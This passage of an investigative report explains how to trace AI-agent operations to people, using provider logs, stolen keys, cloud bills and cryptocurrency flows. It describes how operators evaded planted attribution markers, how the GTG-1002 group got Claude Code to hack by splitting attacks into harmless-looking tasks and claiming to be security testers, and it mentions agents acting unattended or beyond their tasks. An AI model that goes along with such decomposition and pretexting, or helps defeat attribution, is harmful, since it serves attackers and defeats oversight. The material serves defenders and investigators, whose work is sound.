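Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent. For conversational agents, they generated 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn conversations. For web-scraping agents, they planted properties in 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking agents, they built one on a small open model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and gave it 15 practice break-ins. The results below are for five planted properties.

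| Agent | Matches needed | Marked inputs found, no evasion | After general rephrasing | After rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing alone did little except in conversations. Rewriting aimed at the listed properties worked very well in conversations, probably because a short message expresses each property only once, while a web page repeats its purpose in the headings, menus and text. Planting nine properties restored most of the loss, and the search still found 84.7% of rewritten conversations. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. Losing details such as a victim's name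 and bank balance makes a scam agent less useful to its owner.

Targeted rewriting also cut the hacking agent's success rate, from 39% to 17% with six planted properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. The rate was 46% on unmarked challenges, so the planted properties themselves seem to have made the challenges harder, which might alert an attentive operator.

The most knowledgeable operator in the tests used the provider's own detectors and dropped any input that contained enough of the listed properties to risk a match. This prevented attribution, but the operator also discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked hacking sessions.

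#### How far the method would get an investigator

Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many innocent accounts. At the strict setting for conversations, which requires six of nine properties, the search found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones. A provider with 100,000 conversations open in the time window would get about 200 innocent matches and probably the right one. A second test with a fresh secret draw would leave fewer than one innocent match on average if the errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because a long and varied conversation that matched by accident once is likely to do so again. Requiring a match in both tests also lowers the chance of finding the right account to about 62%.

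Chocron and colleagues intend people to review the resulting list, and the provider does not show the authority unrelated conversations. This partly addresses Pfefferkorn's worry about searches that sweep in strangers, but 200 strangers is still a lot for one request. An authority should probably try a random code first, even against a suspected criminal, because it produces almost no false matches and the suspect may not have bothered to use a filter.

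The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions, and nobody has run the search on a real provider's logs. The search also works only if providers are honest and agree to take part, and if the agent is still active. If the agent has stopped, an investigator could instead search for an unusual string it had already read, such as one of the victim's filenames, provided the prompts still exist.

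A successful search identifies an account, and the paper treats the account holder as the operator. This is reasonable for a company's runaway agent but wrong if somebody stole the API key.

### GTG-1002: human decisions in a provider's logs

A provider can also detect an operation itself. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that Chocron and colleagues cite, which targeted roughly thirty organisations, and named the group behind it GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a ten-day investigation in which the company banned accounts, notified victims and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

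The group had built a framework around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless alone. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. The humans chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take.

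Two of the report's examples give times:

| Task | Claude's work | Human's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes, reviewing the findings and approving the attack |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes, reviewing the findings and approving what to take |

If a human has to approve each attack, then a human is directing the operation, even if that person accounts for only 1% of the working time. Headlines about an attack that was 90% autonomous can easily give the impression that no one was directing it.

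The 80 to 90% figure is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic based it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than anyone could type. That is strong evidence that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how much of the thinking people had done beforehand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He thought the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

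#### From the logs to a government

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted. Anthropic's report doesn't explain why, but Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence that he could not disclose.

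The working hours are good evidence that people were involved. An agent running on its own does not need to stop for the weekend, as the MJ Rathbun account's 59 hours of continuous activity showed, but an agent that needs approvals stops when the people who give them go home. The hours are weaker evidence of a state, because private companies in China also keep office hours and a careful foreign group could copy the schedule. The attribution to a government therefore rests mainly on the infrastructure and the targets, which outsiders could not check.

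That was the critics' main complaint. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical details such as IP addresses that help other defenders look for the same attacker. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked how often humans had stepped in and which tasks AI had actually accelerated. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have agreements with it. Some qualified outsiders can therefore check the finding, but a court or a journalist would still have to trust Anthropic.

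Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later cases make their choice look less strange. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a Russian espionage group and the Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates, both of which relied heavily on Claude. The report also included domains, IP addresses and other indicators for several cases, which partly answers Beaumont's objection.

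In the 2026 cases, people kept much the same decisions for themselves, mainly choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. But some components ran unattended. The Chinese-speaking group used thirteen agents to collect documents on a fixed schedule, and the Russian group used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens. An investigator who looked only at those logs would see no human activity, and would need the rest of the account to find the person who had set up the automation.

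### Storm-2139: when the key belongs to a victim

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' stolen API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Keys often leak because programmers leave them in published code, which thieves search with software. Microsoft called the network behind the thefts Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others adapted them and supplied access to users, and the users made images that included nonconsensual sexual pictures of celebrities.

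A user typed a request into a program called de3u. The program sent it to the network's reverse proxy, a server that added a stolen key and forwarded the request to Azure through a tunnel operated by the internet company Cloudflare. Because the key was valid, Azure ran the request on the account the key belonged to.

The keys could be traced to accounts and invoices, but those belonged to the companies that had lost the keys, not the people using them. Azure customers pay for what they use, so each company was billed for the use of its key and might notice only when the bill arrived. Microsoft claims the value of the services as its own loss, and puts it above the $5,000 minimum that US computer-crime law requires, so it may have absorbed at least some of the charges.

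Azure's logs could not identify the users either, because every request came through the proxy. But the proxy logged the text prompts and saved each finished image to a computer rented from Amazon in Virginia. People who resell stolen access need to manage their customers, so they tend to create the records that the provider lacks.

#### How Microsoft found names

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the network depended on. When the court unsealed the filings in January, people on the channels Microsoft was monitoring began to guess who the defendants were. One anonymous post said that a member called "Fiz" had leaked a real first name on two coding sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers and blamed each other.

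By the end of February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, who it believed lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft considered the four named people primary players in the scheme.

The amended complaint ties them to the operation through the tools. It alleges, for example, that Fiz controlled the website that distributed de3u and the GitHub repository that held its code, and that others had proxy domains and stolen keys. It says they were identified through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the legal procedure for demanding evidence, so registrars and hosting companies may have supplied some of the records.

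These are allegations in a civil case, and the public evidence linking aliases to legal names is uneven. Rivals have reasons to lie, and anyone can post a stranger's LinkedIn page. Control of a code repository is better evidence because it can be checked against the host's sign-in records. The tips were probably most useful to Microsoft as leads.

Storm-2139 also shows that investigators can learn from how people respond when a website is seized or a key is cancelled. An agent may try another one, but it is much less likely than a group of people to argue about whose fault it was.

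#### Stolen keys in AI-run attacks

Storm-2139's users generated images with stolen keys, but attackers now also use such keys to run agents. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a key, run attacks at someone else's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners'. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Another group automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

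To separate a thief's requests from the key owner's, an investigator can look for a new IP address, different client software or requests that suddenly concern other companies' networks. If an agent switches keys mid-task, its next request usually repeats the earlier conversation history under a different customer's account. A provider can search for this overlap to link several victims to one operation, as long as it issued all the keys.

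The owner of a stolen key is also a useful witness. They may know where the key was stored and who had access to it, and the place it leaked from may have logs that show who took it.

### Resellers and shared keys

Many people use models through an intermediary. A legitimate one, such as OpenRouter, offers models from many sources through one account, so the company hosting a model may know only the intermediary, which knows the customer. An investigator then usually needs to make one more legal request.

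Users are harder to identify behind fraudulent resellers, which pool stolen keys and fake accounts and may keep poor records or refuse to cooperate. Anthropic found that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had reached Claude partly through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Some accounts there also carried requests from other Chinese AI companies, so an account of this kind may not have a single user.

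The person typing a prompt doesn't always know which company receives it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. An investigator who found an incriminating prompt in one of those accounts would be wrong to assume that whoever opened the account had written it.

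Providers can still sometimes trace the organisation behind the pool. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts used by DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, that had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* adds that Anthropic compared IP addresses and looked at infrastructure. This is the same clustering method used on registration records, but an account in daily use provides many more details to compare.

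People also get careless. A Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles relied on resellers and throwaway accounts, but Anthropic also found accounts that the studio's employees held directly.

Sharing a key inside an ordinary company causes a milder version of the same problem. If forty programmers and six automated jobs use one key, the provider can identify the company but not the person. The company may be able to narrow down who used the key from its own server logs and its records of who could read the key. Microsoft advises customers to replace keys with individual sign-ins for important systems, which would also make an investigation easier.

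### Models that run on the operator's own machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it without going through a provider. No company then logs the prompts. An investigator should first check that the operator ran the model this way, because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies that keep accounts and logs.

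A small model can run privately on a good laptop, but a large one needs several expensive graphics processors (GPUs), which somebody has to buy or rent. A purchase may leave an order, a delivery address and a warranty registration, and heavy use may show up in the electricity bill. A rental leaves a cloud account, a payment and a record of the hours used, and the proposed US identity checks for cloud customers would have added a verified name. These records show who had the equipment and when, but not what it was used for, since gamers and university laboratories buy the same processors.

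When an operator runs a model privately, the machine itself may be the best evidence. Most harnesses save transcripts so that the agent can resume its work, and the operator may still have them months after a provider would have deleted its copy. But investigators have to find the machine first, and the operator can wipe it, so privately run models tend to leave either a lot of evidence or very little.

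### Reading a cloud bill

For many agents, the harness runs on a rented server. The server bill can help an investigator distinguish between explanations of who is behind an operation, especially alongside the provider's record of sign-ins and changes.

A company that pays its cloud bill by monthly invoice has usually signed a contract and has an accounts department that can identify who ordered the service. A personal card points to the cardholder or, if it was stolen, to the thief. A virtual card, which is a temporary number linked to another account, looks anonymous to the cloud company, but the issuer generally knows which account it is. A prepaid card may lead only to the shop that sold it.

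Cloud companies give free credit to new customers, start-ups and researchers. Start-ups and university projects often have to apply for it, and the application may name a person and describe their plans. The cloud company pays for the credit without knowing what it is used for. Credit also removes a common means of discovery, because no cardholder sees an unexpected charge. Free trials require much less information than these applications, and fraudsters open them in bulk.

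An account opened four days before the attack and used for nothing else suggests preparation. If the account is six years old and has always hosted a shoe shop, it is more likely that someone stole it or that a legitimate agent exceeded its task. Criminals buy old accounts for this reason, so it is also worth checking an old account for signs that it was hijacked or sold.

Investigators can learn little from steady cloud spending through nights and weekends, because ordinary web servers produce the same pattern. They can learn more from changes. Someone may have added a larger server an hour after the agent ran out of memory, or shut everything down on the day a newspaper reported the attack. The cloud company's administrative log should show whether a person signed in to make the change or a program used a key. A sudden jump in spending on a quiet account is a typical sign of theft, particularly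 if it occurs in a region where the customer has never rented anything.

When a payment fails because a card has expired or reached its limit, the cloud company emails the customer, retries the charge for several days and eventually suspends the account. If a new card appears within the hour, a person or some software is monitoring the account. If a company's finance department calls to ask what the charge is for, the agent may be running without its owner's knowledge. If nobody responds and the server shuts down, the deployer may have abandoned the operation.

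None of these reactions to a failed payment is conclusive. Automatic top-ups can keep an account funded without anyone's attention, and an agent with access to a mailbox and a second card could enter the new number itself. A person directing the agent may also let the account lapse because it is no longer needed. Investigators would be unwise to cause a payment failure to see who reacts, since this could warn the suspect or destroy stored files. Past failures are safer to study, and an account that has run for a year has often had one.

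### Estimating what an operation costs to run

Investigators may have the bill for only part of an operation, or for none of it. They can then estimate the running cost from what the agent did:

running cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + server hours × hourly price

The victim's logs are a starting point for the number of tokens. Suppose they show an agent issuing 14,400 commands over ten days, or one a minute, and that investigators assume one model call per command. They also assume that each call sends 30,000 tokens, because the harness repeats the conversation every time, and gets 500 back. Many providers charge much less for repeated text that they have recently processed, which they call cached input. Suppose nine-tenths of the input qualifies. All the figures in this example are invented:

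| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 43.2 million tokens | $3 per million | $129.60 |
| Cached input | 388.8 million tokens | $0.30 per million | $116.64 |
| Output | 7.2 million tokens | $15 per million | $108.00 |
| Two rented servers | 480 hours | $0.10 per hour | $48.00 |
| Total | | | $402.24 |

Without the discount for cached input, the total would be $1,452. If the agent ran on a private model, the investigator would replace the token charges with the cost of a suitable GPU server. At a hypothetical rate of $2.50 an hour, ten days would cost $600.

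The number of calls is usually the weakest assumption. The estimate will be too high if one call produced a script that ran a thousand commands. It will be too low if the agent made many calls that this victim never saw, which may happen while it is planning, failing or attacking somebody else. A range, such as $300 to $3,000, is therefore better than a single figure, and it should be based on the prices that applied on the dates in question. If investigators can get the provider's record of metered usage, they don't need to estimate.

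Even a rough range helps investigators check whether the known accounts could have paid for the operation. If the suspect's account shows $60 of model use over the ten days, most of the work probably went through another account, a stolen key or a private machine, and the investigator should keep looking. If it shows $9,000, the agent was probably doing something else as well. The same estimate is also one half of the funding-gap test for an agent that may be paying its own costs.

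The estimate also limits what anyone can infer from an operation's scale. A student could afford a few hundred dollars, so ten days of continuous hacking is no longer a sign of a wealthy sponsor. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its 2026 cases, in which a lone hacktivist, a criminal group and a state-linked spy all ran campaigns that would once have needed teams.

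## Cryptocurrency flows

Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency, so an operator can rent a server without using a payment card. Extortionists usually demand cryptocurrency too. These payments leave a public, permanent record that contains no names. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* quotes a US court calling such transactions "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public".

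### What a ledger records and omits

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and check. Each entry in Bitcoin's ledger lists the sending addresses, the receiving addresses and the amounts. Anyone can generate an address for free with software, and many wallets create a new one for each payment they receive. Spending the coins at an address requires a signature made with the matching secret key.

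The Bitcoin network adds transactions in batches called blocks, about every ten minutes. A block's timestamp can be off by an hour or more, so investigators who need an exact time have to get it elsewhere, for example from the victim's emails.

The blockchain does not record a payment's purpose, the IP address it came from, or payments within a single company. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues pointed out that two customers of the same exchange (a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money) can pay each other without any entry on the blockchain, because the exchange only changes its own books. Investigators therefore can't trace funds beyond an exchange until it discloses its records.

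To get from addresses to names, someone has to connect at least a few addresses with known parties. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this by making 344 transactions with exchanges, casinos, shops and other services, and recording the addresses those services used. They also paid four services that promised to disguise where coins came from. One stole the money, and another twice sent the researchers their own coins back, possibly because it had no other customers.

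Tracing companies now do the same work on a much larger scale. Raman and Armstrong (2024), of TRM Labs, one such company, describe starting with addresses that analysts have identified first-hand, such as one a ransomware gang gave its victim. Software then looks for other addresses that behave the same way.

### Tracing a ransom step by step

Suppose an agent has extorted bitcoin from two companies. The letters in this invented example stand for addresses:

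| Transaction | Money from | Money to | Network fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange X | A: 0.0200 | Paid by the exchange |
| 2 | First victim | B: 0.3000 | Paid by the victim |
| 3 | Second victim | C: 0.2500 | Paid by the victim |
| 4 | A: 0.0200, B: 0.3000, C: 0.2500 | D: 0.5600, E: 0.0098 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | E: 0.0098 | F: 0.0060, G: 0.0037 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | D: 0.5600, with hundreds of other addresses | A large wallet at exchange Y | Paid by the exchange |

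The investigator starts with B and C, the addresses the victims paid.

**Grouping addresses that spend together.** Transaction 4 spends coins from addresses A, B and C. It needs a signature for each address, so one party probably held all three keys. The investigator can add A, which neither victim had seen, to the group.

**Recognising change.** Bitcoin software has to spend the whole of any amount it has received and send any surplus back to the payer, usually to a new address. So one of D and E is probably the payment and the other is the change. If E were the payment, any one of the three addresses could have covered it, and the wallet would have had no reason to combine them. A payment of 0.5600 to D would have needed all three. D's amount is also rounder, as prices tend to be. E is therefore probably the change and belongs to the group, and by similar reasoning G probably does too.

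Wallet A received its first coins from exchange X before either victim had paid, so they could not have been ransom money. Exchange X can look up which customer withdrew the 0.0200 bitcoin to A.

Tracing the payment forward shows that the coins at D moved, together with hundreds of other deposits, into a wallet that tracing companies have already labelled as exchange Y's. D was probably a deposit address that Y had assigned to one customer, and Y can look up who that was. F might belong to a company that processes payments for a hosting firm, which would lead to the agent's server.

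The investigator can now ask two exchanges for the account holder's name. If both give the same name, that person probably paid the first costs and received the ransom. If the names differ, one may belong to someone whose account the operator stole, bought or rented.

Each transfer beyond those in this short example makes the result less certain, because the coins may have changed owners. If the operator used G to buy a laptop from a stranger, the next exchange customer on the trail is the seller.

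### How tracing differs on Ethereum

Ethereum and similar blockchains work more like banks, keeping a running balance for each account. A payment reduces one balance and increases another. Suppose the victims had instead sent $20,000 and $15,000 of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The operator's account would show $35,000 coming in, $34,000 going to an exchange, $400 to a hosting firm and a balance of $600.

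Ethereum transactions don't combine inputs or return change, so an investigator can't use the two main methods from the Bitcoin example. But people tend to keep using the same Ethereum account, which puts more of their history in one place.

Investigators also link separate Ethereum accounts through shared deposit addresses and the source of the ether used for network fees. Exchanges commonly give each customer a personal deposit address, so two accounts that send money to the same one probably belong to the same customer. An account normally has to pay network fees in ether, Ethereum's own currency, even to send a stablecoin. A new account that holds only stablecoins therefore normally can't send them until it receives some ether, which often comes from an exchange or another of the owner's accounts.

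Software can also recognise how a company handles money. Raman and Armstrong cite an early project that used machine learning to label a million Ethereum wallets as belonging to exchanges. Tracing gets harder when someone moves funds from one blockchain to another, because the investigator may have to match the two halves of the transfer by amount and time.

### What the payments suggest about a person

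Funding from a verified exchange account points to whoever opened that account, but it is much weaker evidence of what they did next. They may have sold the coins to a stranger for cash or paid for what they thought was a harmless experiment. Timing can help, since a withdrawal that exactly covers a month's server rental and was made an hour before someone rented the server is harder to explain as a coincidence than one made the previous year.

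Spending on personal things is evidence of a human beneficiary, because an AI agent has no use for a flat or a plane ticket. If investigators found such spending in 30 of 100 cases in which a person profits and in 1 of 100 in which nobody does (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 30. That 1 case might involve an agent that paid someone to collect a parcel, who then spent the money on rent. Investigators should therefore check whether the person received most of the proceeds or only a plausible wage.

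If the wallet is used only to pay for servers and model use, the operator may be a self-funding agent, or a careful human who keeps the business account separate or hasn't taken a profit yet. If this pattern appeared in 60 of 100 cases without a human beneficiary and 20 of 100 with one, the likelihood ratio would be only 3. The longer the pattern lasted, the stronger the evidence against a human beneficiary would be, since most criminals eventually want to spend what they steal, but some people leave large sums alone for years.

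Money that nobody has moved is even harder to interpret. The owner may be waiting for the police to lose interest or may have lost the key, or the wallet may be controlled by an AI agent with no instructions for what to do next.

### Who signed the transaction?

A valid signature looks the same whether a person pressed a button or a program used the key. Finding the key on someone's laptop shows that they could have signed, but so could any other person or program with a copy.

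Meiklejohn and colleagues faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. The company Casascius sold physical coins that contained a secret key. Casascius knew the key when it made the coin, the buyer learned it on receiving the coin, and an exchange learned it if the buyer redeemed the coin there. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore defined the controller of an address as whoever was expected to take part in its transactions, which in this example was the exchange after redemption.

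This definition separates control from ownership, because a wallet company controls its customers' addresses although the customers own the money. It is less useful when an agent and its deployer both have the key and either could be expected to use it.

Investigators need records from outside the ledger to tell whether a person or the AI agent made a payment. A transcript from the software running the agent might show it calling its payment tool two seconds before the transaction reached the network. If a wallet company signs transactions for the customer, its logs may show whether the request came through an API key or from someone signed in to the website. Some wallets require a second key for large payments, and the person who holds it may be approving each one.

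Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that agents already hold wallets and transact without human approval for each payment, although most have limits on what they can spend or do. Somebody usually chose those limits. If a program on the blockchain enforces them, the ledger shows when they changed and which account changed them. That record can be better evidence of human control than the payments, although an agent may also hold the key to that account.

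### How often the grouping methods fail

Grouping addresses that spend together is the safer of the two Bitcoin methods, because strangers seldom share secret keys. But it misses any address that never spends alongside another. It also mistakes several people for a single owner when they deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, a technique called CoinJoin. Even a correct group may belong to an exchange and hold money belonging to thousands of customers.

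Identifying which output of a transaction is change returned to the sender is riskier. Meiklejohn and colleagues treated an output as change if it was the only one in the transaction going to an address that had never appeared before. They reasoned that wallets create change addresses automatically and don't reuse them, so if an address received money again later, they had probably mislabelled it. By this test, 13% of their labels were wrong.

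Many of these apparent errors came from dice games that paid winnings back to the address the bet came from. Ignoring those cases cut the rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address cut it to 0.17%. The method still produced a false "super-cluster" of 1.6 million addresses, which combined the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and several other services. The researchers had to add further rules and remove some errors by hand. They could then name the controllers of more than 1.8 million addresses, starting from 1,070 that they had identified themselves.

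A small error rate can do this much damage because one wrong link joins two whole groups of addresses. If the software misclassifies a single payment from Mt. Gox to Silk Road as change, it merges all of Mt. Gox's addresses with all of Silk Road's.

Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured the problem on a much larger set of transactions. They looked for transactions whose change address was revealed later, when the owner spent its coins together with coins from one of the original addresses. In the example above, this would have happened if transaction 5 had spent E together with another coin at A. After filtering, they had 35.26 million transactions whose change address they could treat as known.

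Möser and Narayanan tested 26 rules for recognising change. Most made few mistakes but found only 10 to 30% of the change outputs. They also compared two ways of combining the rules, each set to mistake about 0.06% of payments for change. A simple vote found 39% of the change, and a machine-learning model found 82%. The model also did well on ransom payments linked to the Locky and Cerber ransomware.

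Merging addresses based on an even stricter version of the model's predictions still wrongly grouped many services together. At the expected error rate of 0.044%, about 310 million transactions would produce more than 100,000 false links. One giant group contained 113 of 273 known services, compared with 177 under the 2013 rule without its manual checks.

Möser and Narayanan fixed most of this by also using the model to recognise payments. They did not merge two groups if the model was confident that one had paid the other. Only seven mergers of two known services remained. The result depended heavily on keeping the error rate low, since allowing a rate of 1% produced 60 such mergers.

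These figures may be too optimistic for a criminal investigation. The known answers came from people who reused addresses or combined coins carelessly, and Möser and Narayanan acknowledge that owners who avoid this are less likely to be in the data. An agent can follow a rule against reusing addresses every time. An investigator should therefore treat a link based only on change as a lead, and check the transaction by hand before using it to accuse someone.

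### The Bitcoin Fog case

The main US court test of these methods is *United States v. Sterlingov*. Roman Sterlingov, a Russian and Swedish citizen, stood trial for running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer (a service that combines customers' coins to hide where they came from). The government's experts used Reactor, a tracing program made by Chainalysis, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog and trace money between the service and Sterlingov.

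According to Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), Reactor groups addresses based on their spending together, on behaviour peculiar to a service, and on outside information such as leaked data and court documents. The defence called Reactor "junk science" and objected that it had no known error rate or peer review.

Fortune (2024) reported that a rival analyst, in a 41-page report supporting the defence, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees tracing companies. Mastercard then withdrew her testimony, telling the court it did so because the data she had relied on was "unverifiable and unauditable".

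The judge admitted the Reactor evidence in February 2024. FBI analyst Luke Scholl testified that investigators routinely check the software's results against records subpoenaed from exchanges, and that the records consistently agree. Undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog, Scholl's manual tracing, and Sterlingov's pretrial testimony about the links between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts also supported the results. Competing software gave similar but slightly different groups. Raman and Armstrong welcome the ruling and disclose that their own company's data served as one of these checks, so they are not neutral about it.

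The most precise figure came from a confidential cooperating defendant, who reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. If the same rate applied to Bitcoin Fog's 900,000 addresses, about 770 would be wrong. Those errors would hardly affect an estimate of the service's size, but they could matter a great deal to someone whose only link to the service was one of those addresses. The figure comes from one review and doesn't count the addresses the software missed.

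The defence was right that nobody had compiled an error rate for Reactor. An official note to the 2023 revision of the federal rule on expert evidence says that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate. If investigators check Reactor against exchange records every day, as Scholl said, they could count how often it is wrong. The court accepted that Reactor was more likely to leave out an address than to include a wrong one.

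A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* reports that he received 150 months in prison. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable.

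The ruling in Sterlingov's case helps prosecutors who want to use ledger tracing, but it doesn't establish that every attribution is right. The prosecution also relied on forum posts, IP addresses and materials found in his possession. In a case against the deployer of an agent, prosecutors would need similar evidence to show that a person controlled the wallet the tracing software had identified.

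### PromptLock: an address in the code

In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used an open-weight OpenAI model to write scripts that could search, copy and encrypt a victim's files. Its instructions for the ransom note included a Bitcoin address.

The Bitcoin address in PromptLock belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified creator, and dates from its first block in January 2009. It was not good evidence that Nakamoto was behind the ransomware, because the address is famous and anyone can paste it into a program. ESET had already suspected that PromptLock was a test or unfinished work. It turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, while testing it.

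In real ransomware, the address is usually better evidence, because the criminals need its private key to collect the money. But a programmer may have left in a placeholder, copied somebody else's code or tried to frame a rival. A language model that writes its own ransom note could reproduce a well-known address from its training data.

An investigator can first check whether money has left the address. If a victim's coins have moved on to other addresses, someone or something has the private key. A suspect can also prove possession of the key by signing a message with it, much as MJ Rathbun's operator could have proved control of an account, but neither check shows who wrote the malware.

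### How agents pay for things

Wu finds that agents mostly pay in stablecoins, particularly USDC, because an agent that buys data or computing power needs a predictable price. Their owners' choices are only part of the reason. In an experiment Wu cites, 36 language models faced 9,000 scenarios involving money, with no currency suggested, and chose stablecoins for 53% of payments but bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings.

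The American exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 as a way for software to pay for things on the web. It revives an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". A purchase usually works like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a market report.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
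4. The server checks the signature and settles the payment, often through a company called a facilitator, which submits the transfer to the blockchain. The server then sends the report.

The agent doesn't need to open an account or give a name. The ledger shows its wallet paying the seller, and the seller and facilitator may log the time and IP address. To find a person, the investigator has to work out who funded the wallet or rented the machine.

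This arrangement can also remove one of the leads on Ethereum, because the facilitator can pay the network fee and a wallet that pays only through x402 may never need any ether. The facilitator's account then appears as the sender of the transaction, and a reader might mistake it for the buyer. The payer's address is in the record of the stablecoin transfer.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, deals with a different problem, which is how a shop or bank can know that a customer authorised what an agent bought. It does this with mandates, which are digital records that someone has signed with a secret key. In the original design, there are three:

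- An intent mandate sets out what the user wants and on what conditions, for example two concert tickets for less than $200 as soon as they go on sale.
- A cart mandate records the exact items and price. The user signs it if they are present to approve the purchase.
- A payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Unlike most payment records, a signed intent mandate is direct evidence of what someone wanted. If a user authorised an agent to buy concert tickets and it bought a list of stolen passwords, the mandate would support the user's claim that the agent exceeded its task. A vague mandate such as "buy whatever you need" would be much weaker evidence. A thief with the user's unlocked phone might also be able to sign a mandate.

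AP2 works with cards, and an extension connects it to x402. The link to a person depends on which company, if any, has checked who is paying:

| How the agent pays | Main records | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Card, with AP2 mandates | Signed authorisation; card issuer's file | Usually direct, through the issuer |
| Stablecoins from an exchange account | Ledger entry; exchange's sign-in and customer records | Usually direct, through the exchange |
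| x402 from a self-custodied wallet | Ledger entry; seller's and facilitator's logs | Indirect, through the wallet's funding or the IP address |
| x402 with AP2 mandates | The same, plus the signed authorisation | Direct only if someone has verified whose key signed it |

AP2 will probably be most useful for disputes about legitimate agents. A criminal has no reason to attach a signed statement of intent to a purchase and can usually find a seller who doesn't ask for one.

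### Freezing stablecoins

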